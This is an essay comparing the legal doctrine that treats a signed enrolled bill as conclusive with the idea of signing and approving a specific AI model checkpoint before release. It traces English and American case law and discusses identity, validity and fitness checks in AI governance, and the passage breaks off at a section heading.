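# Signed laws and signed AI models: can the enrolled Act doctrine guide release decisions?

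## What is being compared when a signed law is set beside a signed AI model?

The enrolled Act doctrine is a rule of proof for cases in which someone asks a court to set a law aside because the legislature broke its own procedure in passing it. A court that follows the doctrine takes the authenticated final text, the copy that the proper officers signed, as proof that the legislature duly passed the law. American courts call this the enrolled-bill rule. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court in Washington, quoted an 1892 Supreme Court decision, *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark*, in stating that a bill with the required signatures "should be deemed complete and unimpeachable".

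Companies that build large AI models, and their regulators, have a similar choice about what to check before a model goes into use. They can check that the model about to run is exactly the one that the responsible people signed and approved, or they can audit how the company made it, including the data, training methods, tests and internal decisions. If the doctrine carries over, the first check might be enough for some purposes. No published work appears to have made this comparison before, and neither the judges who wrote about statutes nor the engineers who wrote about software have endorsed it.

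### From bill to enrolled bill

A bill in the United States Congress goes through a series of official copies. One is the engrossed bill, the formal reprint of the text on which one house takes its final vote. The House prints its engrossed bills on blue paper and the Senate on white, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Legislation* (2024). The Clerk of the House or the Secretary of the Senate signs the copy to attest that it is accurate. The copy then goes to the other house, which attaches any amendments it adopts. An engrossed bill is good evidence of what one house did, but it is not yet law, and the other house may never agree to it.

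Once both houses have agreed to a text, clerks in the house where the bill began prepare the final copy, called the enrolled bill. The Speaker of the House and then the presiding officer of the Senate sign it to confirm that it is the text their houses passed. Federal statute requires both signatures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enrollment of Legislation*. An officer of the originating house delivers the bill to the White House, where a stamp records the date and time of arrival. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or return it with objections. If the President does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress's adjournment prevents its return.

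The clerks who prepare the enrolled bill have almost no discretion. House precedent forbids them to make any change, "however unimportant", in the agreed text. In the Congress of 2005 and 2006, correcting "point" to "pound" in one bill required a concurrent resolution, which both houses must adopt. If the presiding officers have already signed the bill, such a resolution cancels their signatures, and they must sign the corrected copy. After enactment, only a new law can make the correction. Under *Jefferson's Manual*, the early guide to congressional procedure, clerks wrote the enrolled text as a single block so that blanks between paragraphs "may not give room to forgery".

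All this care is meant to ensure that the officers sign the text the houses voted for. That did not happen with the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service, the engrossed copy of a Senate amendment contained an inadvertent error that misstated what the Senate had done, and the House agreed to the text without correcting it. Before the bill reached the President, the text was changed to what each house had apparently meant, although neither had adopted a resolution to authorise the change. Several parties sued. No court has struck down any part of the Act, and the decisions have relied at least in part on the enrolled-bill rule.

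In Britain, by contrast, from 1497 to 1849 the engrossed parchment itself became the original Act once the monarch assented, with any clauses added at third reading stitched on, according to The National Archives' *Original Acts of Parliament and Royal Assent*. This meant nobody had to prepare a separate final copy. Parliament now has two record copies of each Act printed. The Clerk of the Parliaments signs one and adds a formula in Norman French, as the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* describes. Under the *Royal Assent Act 1967*, a bill to which the monarch has assented by letters patent becomes "duly enacted" when that assent is announced, either to both houses together or to each separately by its Speaker.

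### From training run to deployed model

The AI counterpart to the text of a law is the model's weights, often billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The weights start out more or less random. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says "snapshot"). A checkpoint is valuable because anyone who has one has most of what is needed to run the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its model GPT-6 Astra lists checkpoint encryption among the company's security measures.

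Training usually has two phases. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, pretraining on large and diverse datasets gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model, its language abilities, and post-training then shaped it into an assistant whose behaviour is meant to fit the company's written values. Both phases change the weights, so developing one model can produce many checkpoints, each a slightly different model.

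Testing starts before training finishes. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers worked for several months on snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training before OpenAI launched it. Some of what they examined was an earlier version of the released model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. But the company generally sets a model's risk level by looking at both the release candidate and the trends leading up to it, so its judgement does not rest on the release candidate alone.

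The release authority is the person or body entitled to approve the result, and at present the companies largely appoint their own. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic's specialists pass their findings to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination of how the model affects the company's published risk assessment.

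Deployment also comes in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process into research, where the company contains models in isolated environments, then internal deployment, then external deployment. A company can use a model internally before there is a final version to sign. Anthropic opened a first version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to give assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. A bill has no equivalent stage, because it binds nobody before it becomes law.

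A signature would apply to the model artefact, meaning the finished files that make up a model ready for use, above all its weights. But the weights do not fully determine what a user encounters. The Anthropic card states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable, however, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. An approval that named only the weights would leave it unclear which of the two products the company had approved.

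### What "authorised" can mean

In an invented case, a company's release board approves checkpoint 41,000, which engineers saved after the 41,000th adjustment of the weights. An engineer then deploys checkpoint 41,500, saved later in the same training run. Asking whether the deployed model was authorised could mean any of three questions, which have different answers.

The identity question is whether the later checkpoint is the exact artefact that the board approved. It is not, because five hundred further adjustments have changed the weights. Anyone with both sets of files can show this, without any knowledge of AI, by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. The answer is the same even if the engineer acted in good faith or thought the later checkpoint was better.

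The validity question is whether the right people gave the approval after the required steps. Nobody approved checkpoint 41,500, so there is no approval to examine for that file. Checkpoint 41,000 has an approval, but the file itself doesn't show whether that approval was valid. An investigator would need the board's records to check whether enough members attended, whether the tests required by company policy had finished before the vote, and whether the results in front of the board came from checkpoint 41,000 or an earlier one.

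The fitness question is whether the artefact is safe enough to deploy, and it remains open for both checkpoints. The extra training may have removed a fault or introduced one. Test results for checkpoint 41,000 are some evidence about a nearby checkpoint from the same run, but it is hard to say how much without testing that checkpoint too.

If the facts were slightly different, the answers would differ in other ways. If the engineer had deployed 41,000 as instructed, but the board had voted before the required tests were complete, the identity check would succeed but the approval would still be defective. If everyone had followed every rule but the tests had missed a serious flaw, the model would be dangerous even though the company had the right file and a valid approval.

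The same distinctions apply to the Deficit Reduction Act. Its identity was not in dispute, because the text that took effect was the text the presiding officers had signed. Its validity was disputed because the House had voted for a different text, the one containing the error. A statute's fitness is mostly a matter of whether it is a good law, which legislators and voters argue about. The enrolled Act doctrine applies only to validity. If a court finds the signatures in order, it treats the question of procedure as closed. This does not establish that the law is wise, and American courts can still strike down a properly enrolled Act whose content violates the Constitution. An AI rule built on the same pattern could make a signature conclusive proof that the board had duly approved a model, but it would give no assurance that the model was safe.

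### The case for checking the object, and the main doubt

In the strongest version of the proposal, a regulator, customer or court checks whether the deployed artefact matches the one that the release authority signed. A computer can make the comparison quickly, and everyone who repeats it on the same files gets the same result. The check also catches the engineer who deploys checkpoint 41,500 instead of the signed one. Even a thorough audit of the training history could miss that, because the history does not record which file the company later deployed.

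The development history, on the other hand, is long, open to dispute and largely confidential. The published card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 alone runs to more than 200 pages. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that its capability assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments" and that it had found oversights late in the evaluation that put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. Competent reviewers could disagree about such a record in good faith. Outsiders also see little of it. Both cards describe the training data as a "proprietary" mix, and *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists Claude Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. A body that had to reconstruct all of this before accepting any approval might wait a long time for an answer that would still be contested.

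The published work closest to the proposal is *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), which concerns individual actions by AI agents and does not discuss enrolled bills. It observes that human institutions handle consequential actions by requiring independently attested evidence at the moment of action, rather than by trying to govern the actor's reasoning. In its scheme, an agent declares an intended action, several parties attest cryptographically that the preconditions hold, and a fixed policy allows or refuses the action. This resembles checking a signed model but requires more, because the attestations must show that the real-world conditions for the action exist, while a signature on a model file can be genuine even if no test results support it. The paper leaves open which actions should be handled this way and what evidence to require.

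The main doubt about the proposal is that a model's danger may come from how its developer trained it and may not show in the finished files. A lawyer can read the whole text of a statute, but nobody can yet read billions of weights and predict everything the model will do.

Some developers already want checks well before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. At that point there is no finished model to sign. OpenAI treats full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

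*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also draws an analogy from aviation. DO-178C, the certification standard for airborne software, requires developers to define their objectives and categories of evidence as part of development. The paper argues that organisations governing AI typically gather their evidence after deployment, once somebody questions compliance. A release board that worked this way would sign before most of the evidence for its decision had been gathered.

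## Why do courts treat the signed text of a law as conclusive?

English judges were the first to develop the rule, when the official copy of an Act was its entry on the parliamentary roll, a parchment record that ended in 1849. *Challenging the Validity of an Act of Parliament* (Swinton, 1976), a study of the English and Commonwealth cases, describes a dispute from 1450 over whether an entry matched what Parliament had agreed to. The Commons had passed an Act summoning John Pylkington to answer a charge of rape before the next Pentecost. Because of the way Acts were then dated, that deadline had already passed, so the Lords changed it to Pentecost 1451. Pylkington objected that the Commons had never agreed to the change. Two judges took his side, and a third, Chief Justice Fortescue, was more cautious. The matter went back to Parliament, and no final judgment survives in the reports.

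The court gave a firmer answer in *The Prince's Case* (1606). James I claimed land in Cornwall for his eldest son. A medieval king had granted the land and the title of Duke of Cornwall to his own eldest son in a charter entered on the roll, but Elizabeth I had since granted the land to one of her subjects. James could recover it only if the charter counted as a statute, and the court held that it did. If a document was on the roll and people had always treated it as an Act, judges would presume that Parliament had authorised it. However, if the entry recorded the assent of the King and the Lords but not of the Commons, the document was not an Act, "for three ought to assent to it". Judges therefore had to read the entry closely, without needing to consult other records.

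*The King v Arundel* (1617) tested this against a conflicting record, the Commons journal. Parliament had passed a private Act, which applies to particular people rather than the general public, to confirm the King's award in a land dispute. As Swinton relates, the Commons had endorsed the bill "subject to the proviso annexed", but the bill that the Lords passed and the King approved had no proviso attached. The journal contained a summary of the missing words. The court held that it had to treat the Commons' assent as absolute because it did not have the terms of any condition before it. It accepted that the journal was useful for following a bill's three readings and the exchanges between the Houses, but said that "when the Act is passed, the journal is expired". The judges kept the exception from 1606 that an Act was invalid, even if sealed, when its record showed a fatal defect on its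 face.

Later lawyers usually quote Lord Campbell's version, from *Edinburgh and Dalkeith Railway v Wauchope* (1842). A railway company had obtained an amendment to its private Act, and Wauchope, who was entitled to royalties under that Act, complained that he had not received the notice that Parliament's standing orders required. Lord Campbell said that a court could look only at the roll. If the roll showed that a bill had passed both Houses and received the royal assent, no court could inquire into how the bill was introduced or what happened to it in Parliament.

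Lord Campbell's remark is weaker authority than it sounds, because it was unnecessary to the decision. Wauchope had abandoned the complaint about notice by the time of the appeal, and he won on how his royalties should be calculated. The remark also concerned a breach of Parliament's own standing orders, and Swinton doubts that it would hold if one House had never agreed to the bill. Parliament itself did not always rely on the rule. When defects were found in the passage of a cotton factories measure of 1829 and a Scottish widows' fund measure of 1843, it repaired them with further legislation, which would have been unnecessary if enrolment cured every defect.

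Swinton also separates two ideas that English judges tended to run together. The enrolment rule is a rule of evidence. It treats the roll as the best proof of what Parliament did, so a court needs no other. Parliamentary privilege is Parliament's right to control its own proceedings without outside interference, and a court that respects it will decline to look at other evidence, however good. The two ideas usually lead to the same result, but not when there is good evidence against the roll.

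### A claim that Parliament was deceived

The rule is especially hard to defend for private Acts, because the person who benefits from one has usually asked Parliament for it and supplied the facts. In *The Earl of Shrewsbury v James Robert Hope Scott and Others* (1859), Chief Justice Cockburn said that if the provisions of an Act were clear, the court did not need to ask whether Parliament had followed its own precautions against deception. Twelve years later, in *Lee v Bude and Torrington Junction Railway Co*, shareholders who owed money on their shares argued that the Act behind the claim had been obtained by fraudulent misrepresentation. Mr Justice Willes replied that if so, "it is for the legislature to correct it by repealing it", and that the courts had to obey the Act until then.

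The fullest modern test was *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974), which the House of Lords decided when it was still Britain's highest court as well as a chamber of Parliament. About a hundred private railway Acts passed before 1845 provided that if a line closed, the land under it would go to the owners on either side. When the British Railways Board saw in the 1960s that it would have to close many lines, it promoted a bill to protect its title to the land. Section 18 of the resulting British Railways Act 1968 appeared at first sight to take away the neighbouring owners' rights without compensation.

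George Pickin, who was interested in preserving railways, wanted to challenge the Board in court. In October 1969 he bought a neighbouring landowner's interest in a piece of the closed Clevedon to Yatton branch line in Somerset, including the rails, sleepers and ballast, for ten shillings, and he sued three days later.

Pickin had two arguments. The first was that the land had already passed to the neighbour under an Act of 1836, before the 1968 Act took effect. Everyone accepted that this ordinary dispute would have to go to trial. The second was that the Board had fraudulently concealed matters from Parliament to obtain section 18. If he could prove this, Pickin said, the court should disregard the section or, failing that, leave it in force but make the Board hold the benefit in trust for him. The second remedy was ingenious because the judges could grant it without saying that anything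 was wrong with the Act. But either remedy would have required a court to find out what the Board had told Parliament and whether Parliament had believed it.

The Court of Appeal would have let the fraud argument go to trial, but the House of Lords reversed that decision and restored an order striking the allegations out of Pickin's case. Lord Reid wrote that the idea of a court disregarding an Act on any ground must seem "strange and startling" to anyone who knew the history of the constitution. Some earlier lawyers had believed that judges could ignore an Act contrary to natural justice, but Lord Reid thought the Revolution of 1688 had made that belief obsolete. The Lords also rejected Pickin's argument that private Acts belonged in a separate class. They made no finding on whether the Board had been honest, because they decided that no court would examine the question.

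In *Manuel v Attorney General* (1982), the Court of Appeal extended this reasoning to a declaration of consent within an Act. 124 Canadian Indian chiefs asked for a declaration that the Canada Act 1982, which ended the British Parliament's part in amending Canada's constitution, was void because the Indian Nations had not consented to it. The judges quoted Lord Morris's view in *Pickin* that courts may hear argument about what an enactment means, but not about whether it should be on the statute book. They assumed for the sake of argument that Parliament could bind itself to obtain consent before passing certain laws. But they said the 1931 statute that the chiefs relied on required only that the later Act declare that a Dominion such as Canada had requested the law and consented to it, not that the Dominion had actually consented. The Canada Act contained that declaration, so the claim failed,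 and the court did not need to ask whether the declaration was true.

### The missing tobacco section

Until *Field v. Clark* (1892), usually known as *Marshall Field*, the US Supreme Court had not decided whether a similar rule protected Acts of Congress. The Chicago firm Marshall Field and two other importers wanted refunds of the duties they had paid on woollen clothing, lace and coloured cotton under the Tariff Act of October 1, 1890. If that Act was void, an 1883 Act with much lower rates was still in force.

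They argued that the signed text was not the text that Congress had passed. Congress had agreed to reduce the tax on tobacco, and section 30 of the bill would have given manufacturers and dealers a rebate on unopened packages for which they had already paid the higher rate. The Senate struck the section out but gave way when the House insisted on it. Yet section 30 was missing from the enrolled bill that the Speaker and the Vice-President signed and President Harrison approved. According to the importers' lawyers, Congress had to pass the rebate as a separate law in its next session. The section had nothing to do with wool or lace, but the lawyers said that the House would never have accepted the tax cut without it and that the whole Act was therefore invalid.

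The importers relied mainly on the journals of the two houses for proof. The Constitution requires each house to keep a journal, and the importers took this to mean that the journal was the best evidence of what had passed. The US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the journal's purpose was to let the public see what its representatives had done. The Constitution did not prescribe how Congress should certify that a bill had passed, so Congress could choose its own method. Since the founding of the government, it had used the signatures of its presiding officers.

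The justices agreed with the importers that the Speaker has no authority to sign a bill that Congress has not passed, and that the President has no authority to approve one. But they held that the two officers' signatures, the President's approval and the deposit of the Act in the public archives were together conclusive proof that Congress had passed it. The importers therefore could not use journals, committee reports or other congressional papers to show that the bill had once contained another section. In principle, a bill that Congress never passed is still not a law, but the doctrine prevents a litigant from proving that Congress did not pass it.

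The Constitution requires Congress to record certain matters in its journals, such as how each member votes on overriding a veto. The justices did not decide what would follow if such an entry were missing.

### Certainty and respect

The Court's first reason was that people rely on statutes, and that "public and private interests of vast magnitude" depended on a signed Act. It cited state judges on the practical problems with using legislative journals to challenge one. Chief Justice Beasley of New Jersey had written that clerks compiled the journals from hasty notes taken in a crowded and distracted assembly, and that anyone with access to the journals could destroy a law by inserting a few lines or replacing one name with another. Mississippi's highest court had been more worried about the number of inquiries. If the journals could override the signed Act, every court, down to the local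 justice of the peace, would have to search them whenever a litigant asked, and the result would always be open to appeal. A Maine court added that nobody should have to search a legislature's journals to find out whether a statute was really law.

These are two separate arguments. Chief Justice Beasley's is about the quality of the journals, so better record-keeping could answer it. The Mississippi court was concerned about how often courts would have to repeat the inquiry and how long a law would stay in doubt, and those problems would remain even if the journals were perfect.

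The second reason was respect for the other branches. The officers' signatures are a formal statement by the two houses that a bill has passed, and the President's approval adds the executive's assurance. Congress and the President are the courts' equals under the Constitution, so in the Court's view judges ought to accept their assurance that the bill had passed. The importers had objected that this rule would let two officers impose on the country a law that Congress had never passed. The Court thought this too remote to consider seriously, because the officers, the committees on enrolled bills and the clerks would all have to conspire.

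That reply does not fully answer the importers, who had not alleged a conspiracy. A section can be left out of a long tariff bill without one. The Court addressed this difficulty more directly when it quoted, with approval, a California judge who thought it "far better" that a provision should occasionally become law "through mistake, or even fraud" than that every statute should be permanently open to attack. Defenders of the doctrine accept that signed texts will sometimes be wrong because they want a statute book that people can use.

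Whether the rule's drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how much uncertainty the alternative would cause, and the Court had more evidence about this than it used. A survey of state law in the government's brief showed that courts in about twenty states already allowed the journals to override or impeach a signed Act. The justices attributed many of those decisions to the particular wording of state constitutions, but they did not ask whether statutes in those states had become unreliable. The survey did offer the justices a little support, since judges in three Arkansas cases had hinted that they would have preferred the English rule.

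### Signing without reading

Four years later, in *Harwood v. Wentworth* (1896), the US Supreme Court faced facts that were harder to dismiss. The legislature of the Arizona Territory had passed an Act reclassifying its counties and setting their officers' pay. In Cochise County, the Act also made the elected recorder the clerk of the county's board of supervisors. Wentworth, the recorder, demanded the clerk's books and papers from Harwood, who refused to hand them over. Harwood argued that the bill both houses passed had contained a clause postponing the Act until January 1, 1897. The signed text lacked that clause, so the Act had taken effect in April 1895.

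Harwood was almost certainly right about the clause. The Speaker and the chief clerks of both houses swore that the bill had contained it when it passed. The parties agreed to treat these statements as true, although Wentworth maintained that no evidence could be used against the signed Act. The clerks said the clause had disappeared while the bill was with the committee on enrolment.

The Speaker also said that he signed bills whenever the committee chairman handed him one, whether or not the house was sitting, and that he did not read them or compare them with anything. If the house was in session, its business continued while he signed. The president of the upper chamber described much the same practice. This differed greatly from the signing "in open session" that the US Supreme Court described in 1892 as a solemn declaration by the whole legislature. The Court nevertheless held that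 *Marshall Field* decided the case and that the Act was unimpeachable.

*Harwood* makes it hard to defend the doctrine by arguing that the signing officers are good witnesses. The Speaker had not checked the text, and he later swore that it was wrong. If the result is right, it must be because someone has to decide conclusively what the legislature passed, and the legislature has given that job to its presiding officers. Their signatures are binding even if they haven't checked the text, so the accuracy of the statute book depends on the clerks and committees who prepare the copy.

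### Thirteen months or thirty-six

The copying error in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 raised the same problem, with better documentary evidence. The error involved a single number, and the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. United States District Court for the District of Columbia* (2007) describes what happened to it. The court took the facts from the complaint and noted that they were largely undisputed.

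In the autumn of 2005 the Senate passed a version of the bill under which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, would pay for certain durable medical equipment for 13 months. A Senate clerk preparing the engrossed copy for the House mistakenly wrote 36 months, and the House passed that copy. At enrolment the clerk noticed the error and changed the figure back to 13. The presiding officers signed the corrected text, and President Bush signed it on February 8, 2006.

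About six weeks later Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, sued. It had no particular interest in medical equipment, but it files many cases, and the same Act raised the fee for filing a civil case in a federal district court from $250 to $350. Like the importers in 1892, it was trying to use a defect in one part of a large statute to escape a charge in another.

Its lawyers argued that *Marshall Field* excluded only the journals, which were the main evidence the importers had used. The D.C. Circuit rejected this. The importers had also produced committee reports and other congressional papers, and the Supreme Court had excluded those too. Both of the Supreme Court's reasons also applied to documents other than journals. For example, a law is just as uncertain if a litigant can attack it with some other document.

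Public Citizen's better argument was that an engrossed bill, unlike a journal, is a signed official text, and the House had voted on this very copy. If journals are suspect because clerks compile them in a hurry and anyone might tamper with them, the engrossed bill deserves more trust. The judges called this beside the point because it did not weaken the concerns about reliance and respect for Congress. They mentioned the breadth of the Act, which also covered deposit insurance, hurricane relief and Medicaid. This answer is consistent with *Marshall Field*, but it does not rely on Chief Justice Beasley's argument. After *Public Citizen*, the rule in the federal courts can no longer rest on the unreliability of the rival record. Public Citizen also relied on a footnote in *United States v. Munoz-Flores*, a 1990 case about where revenue bills must begin, but the D.C. Circuit did not accept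 that the footnote had changed anything.

The trial court had dismissed the case because the complaint did not state a valid claim, which would normally count as a decision on the merits. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal but did not treat it as one. It compared the enrolled-bill rule to the rule that stops former spies from suing the government over secret contracts, which exists to prevent an inquiry from starting, not merely to defeat the claim at the end of one. When a properly signed bill exists, a court must reject the challenge before it considers whether the two houses passed the same text. The judges therefore did not rule that the Act had been validly passed, nor did they decide whether Public Citizen was entitled to sue.

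In 1892 the Supreme Court treated the signed bill as evidence, calling it conclusive proof that Congress had passed it. By 2007 the D.C. Circuit was treating the rule as a bar on asking whether Congress had passed the bill, which is closer to what Swinton describes as parliamentary privilege. The result for Public Citizen was the same either way, but the second account is more honest in a case like this one, because it is awkward to say that a signature proves the House voted for 13 months when everyone in the courtroom knows it voted for 36.

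Federal courts have extended the same approach to other official certificates. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), opponents of the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote, disputed its ratification by Tennessee and West Virginia. The Supreme Court held that the states' authenticated notices to the Secretary of State were conclusive. In 1904 an appeals court refused to let a litigant show that the President had approved an Act on a different date from the one printed in the official statutes.

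### What a court may still decide

All these cases concern proof that a legislature passed a particular text. When courts interpret that text, they may still consult the papers that the doctrine otherwise excludes. The Supreme Court made this clear in *US National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), where a statute's punctuation pointed to one meaning but there were grounds for thinking that Congress had intended another. As the D.C. Circuit quotes it, the Court said that *Marshall Field* "places no limits on the evidence" a judge may use to interpret a bill that has passed Congress.

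The Deficit Reduction Act illustrates the difference between disputing what a signed law means and disputing whether Congress validly passed it. A company that rents out wheelchairs could go to court over whether a certain model counts as durable medical equipment, and could cite committee reports to support its reading. But it could not use the engrossed bill to argue that the 13-month limit is void because the House voted for 36. The distinction is less clear when a copying error produces nonsense, because a judge who tries to read the statute sensibly may end up correcting the error and treating the correction as interpretation.

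Courts can also fill a gap in the signed document. In *Gardner v. The Collector*, which the US Supreme Court discussed in *Marshall Field*, the President's approval on an enrolled Act gave the month and day but not the year. The Court allowed the journals to supply the year. Nobody disputed that the Act existed or what it contained, and the journals completed the record without contradicting it.

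Lord Reid's speech in *Pickin* left no room for a judge to disregard an Act because of its content, so an English court in 1974 could do little with section 18 except interpret it. American courts, by contrast, do review an Act's content, as the Supreme Court did in *Marshall Field*. After refusing to hear about the missing tobacco section, the justices considered section 3 of the same Act, which allowed the President to suspend the duty-free import of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries that taxed American products unfairly. The importers argued that this gave the President a power to make law that only Congress could exercise. The Court reviewed a century of similar statutes, beginning with one from George Washington's presidency, and upheld the section, although two justices disagreed on this point.

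## When do courts look behind the signed text?

Some constitutional rules govern how Congress passes a law, such as the Origination Clause of the US Constitution, which requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. If such a bill starts in the Senate and both houses then pass it, Congress has broken the Constitution, even though the signed text is accurate and its content may be harmless. *Marshall Field* did not settle whether the officers' signatures protect an Act from that complaint.

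The question reached the Supreme Court in *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990). German Munoz-Flores had pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours involving people evading immigration officers, and a magistrate ordered him to pay a "special assessment" of $25 for each. He argued that the statute imposing the assessment was a revenue bill that had started in the Senate. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed and cancelled the $50.

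The federal government argued that courts should stay out of such disputes. By passing the bill, it said, the House had already decided that the bill either was not a revenue bill or had originated in the House, and a judge who disagreed would show the House a lack of respect. Justice Marshall, writing for the majority, replied that this argument would rule out every constitutional challenge, because Congress implicitly judges each law it passes to be constitutional. The government also argued that the House could protect its own privilege by voting such bills down. Marshall answered that courts still had a duty to review what Congress enacted, and that an Act that violated the Origination Clause was no more immune from that review than one that violated the First Amendment. Munoz-Flores still lost, because the Court held that the statute was not a revenue bill. The money went to a fund for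 crime victims, and only a small surplus could ever reach the general Treasury.

### The disputed footnote

The majority addressed *Marshall Field* in the opinion's fourth footnote, which lawyers have argued about ever since. It described the 1892 decision as one about the evidence a court would consider in deciding whether a bill had passed. The Court had deferred to Congress then, the majority explained, because no constitutional rule governed how Congress should authenticate a bill. But the majority said *Marshall Field* "does not apply" "where, as here, a constitutional provision is implicated". Judge Graves (2025) quoted the footnote at length in *State of Texas v. Bondi*, a case about voting by proxy.

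Justice Scalia agreed that Munoz-Flores should lose but thought the Court should not have examined where the bill started. Congress had sent it to the President with the label "H. J. Res.", which marks a joint resolution of the House. In Scalia's view, the label established the bill's origin as firmly as the signed text established its wording. He wrote that courts should not dispute the label, just as they would not dispute Congress's assertion that a bill had passed "by the requisite quorum" (with enough members present to do business). Like the Court in 1892, he cited certainty and respect between the branches.

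Read literally, the footnote's last sentence would leave little of *Marshall Field* in force. The Constitution requires both houses to pass the same text, so any claim that they passed different texts "implicates" a constitutional provision. When Public Citizen asked the Supreme Court to review its defeat over the Deficit Reduction Act, it relied on this reading to argue that *Marshall Field* no longer covered any case about a constitutional requirement for enacting laws. The Court declined to hear the case.

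The D.C. Circuit had found that reading implausible. In a passage that Graves later quoted, it doubted that the Supreme Court would overrule the doctrine in "the last two sentences of an obscure footnote". Munoz-Flores disputed only what kind of bill the one containing the provision was, and the officers' signatures carried less weight on that question. He had never denied that Congress passed the provision.

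This narrower reading better reconciles the two decisions. A presiding officer can certify which text the houses passed, but has no special authority on whether a $25 charge counts as raising revenue. However, Scalia's quorum example does not fit clearly into either category. Someone who says that a house lacked a quorum accepts that it voted on the signed text, but claims that the vote had no legal effect.

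### Counting who was present

The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* (2014). The President may fill vacant offices without the Senate's consent while the Senate is in recess. President Obama appointed three members of the federal labour board this way in January 2012. The Senate was then meeting every few days for very short sessions at which it planned to do no business. A bottling company that had lost a case before the board argued that the Senate had not been in recess, so the appointments were void. The government replied that the short sessions did not count, partly because almost no senators attended them.

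The justices refused to investigate attendance. As Graves quotes the decision, they said that judges "cannot easily determine" who is on the floor during a particular session, and that trying to would risk interfering with the legislature. Senate rules presume a quorum unless a senator who is present questions it. If the Senate's journal showed a quorum "under a valid Senate rule", the Court would not consider an argument that too few senators had been there. The Court therefore accepted the Senate's record and held the President's appointments invalid.

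The word "valid" leaves courts free to decide whether the rule itself complies with the Constitution. The Supreme Court had done this in *United States v. Ballin*, decided on the same day in 1892 as *Marshall Field*. A new House rule let the Speaker count toward a quorum members who were in the chamber but refused to vote. On a bill to tax worsted cloth as woollen cloth, 138 members voted yes and 3 voted no. By adding the silent members, the Speaker reached 212, enough for a quorum at that time. An importer challenged the tariff. The Court upheld the rule, but it said that the question was "as to the validity of this rule" and that a house "may not by its rules ignore constitutional restraints".

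The same justices refused to hear evidence that a section was missing from one tariff Act, but agreed to consider whether the House had lawfully counted its members when it passed another. They saw no conflict between the two decisions, and for more than a century courts had little need to define the boundary between them.

### Two hundred and twenty-six proxies

The COVID-19 pandemic led courts to look behind the signed text. In May 2020 the House adopted a resolution that let absent members vote by proxy. A member could send the Clerk a signed letter naming a colleague to vote for them and record them as present. The resolution expressly counted these members towards a quorum, and the next House renewed proxy voting.

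On December 23, 2022, the House used proxy voting to pass the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2023, a spending package of about $1.7 trillion. According to Judge Wilson (2026) in *State of Texas v. Blanche*, 225 members voted in favour, 201 voted against and one voted "present". Of these 427 members, 226 took part by proxy. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, said the bill was leaving the floor "without a physical quorum present" and asked what could be done about it. G.K. Butterfield, the presiding member, replied that a quorum was present under the rules of the House. The presiding officers of both houses then signed the bill, and President Biden signed it into law.

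The package included the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments to working conditions for staff who are pregnant or have recently given birth. Texas, a large employer, sued in 2023. It relied on the Quorum Clause, under which a majority of each house "shall constitute a Quorum to do Business". This argument applied to the whole package, but Texas asked the court to block only the pregnancy provisions and a $20 million immigration programme.

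In *State of Texas v. Department of Justice* (2024), a federal trial court in the Northern District of Texas allowed the claim about pregnant workers to proceed but held that Texas had no standing to challenge the immigration programme. The federal government argued that the court could not look behind the signed bill. The judge disagreed for two reasons. First, the enrolled Act doctrine bars arguments that a particular text did not pass, but this dispute was about a clear constitutional limit, not a conflict between legislative records. Second, the court had to decide whether the proxy rule was constitutional before it could decide whether the rule had produced a quorum. The judge found the rule unconstitutional and barred the federal government from enforcing the pregnancy provisions against Texas.

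The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026) reports that a three-judge panel reversed the decision in August 2025 by two votes to one. Graves wrote for the majority, and Wilson dissented. In January 2026 most of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case, and their order, *State of Texas v. Bondi* (2026), vacated the panel's opinion. On November 20, 2026, the full court ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight, with Wilson writing for the majority and Graves for the dissenters.

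Despite the reversal, the panel and the full court both held that the doctrine did not prevent them from hearing the case, because the parties did not dispute any fact about how the bill had passed. The two rulings differed on what the Constitution means by a quorum.

### Why the signatures did not end the case

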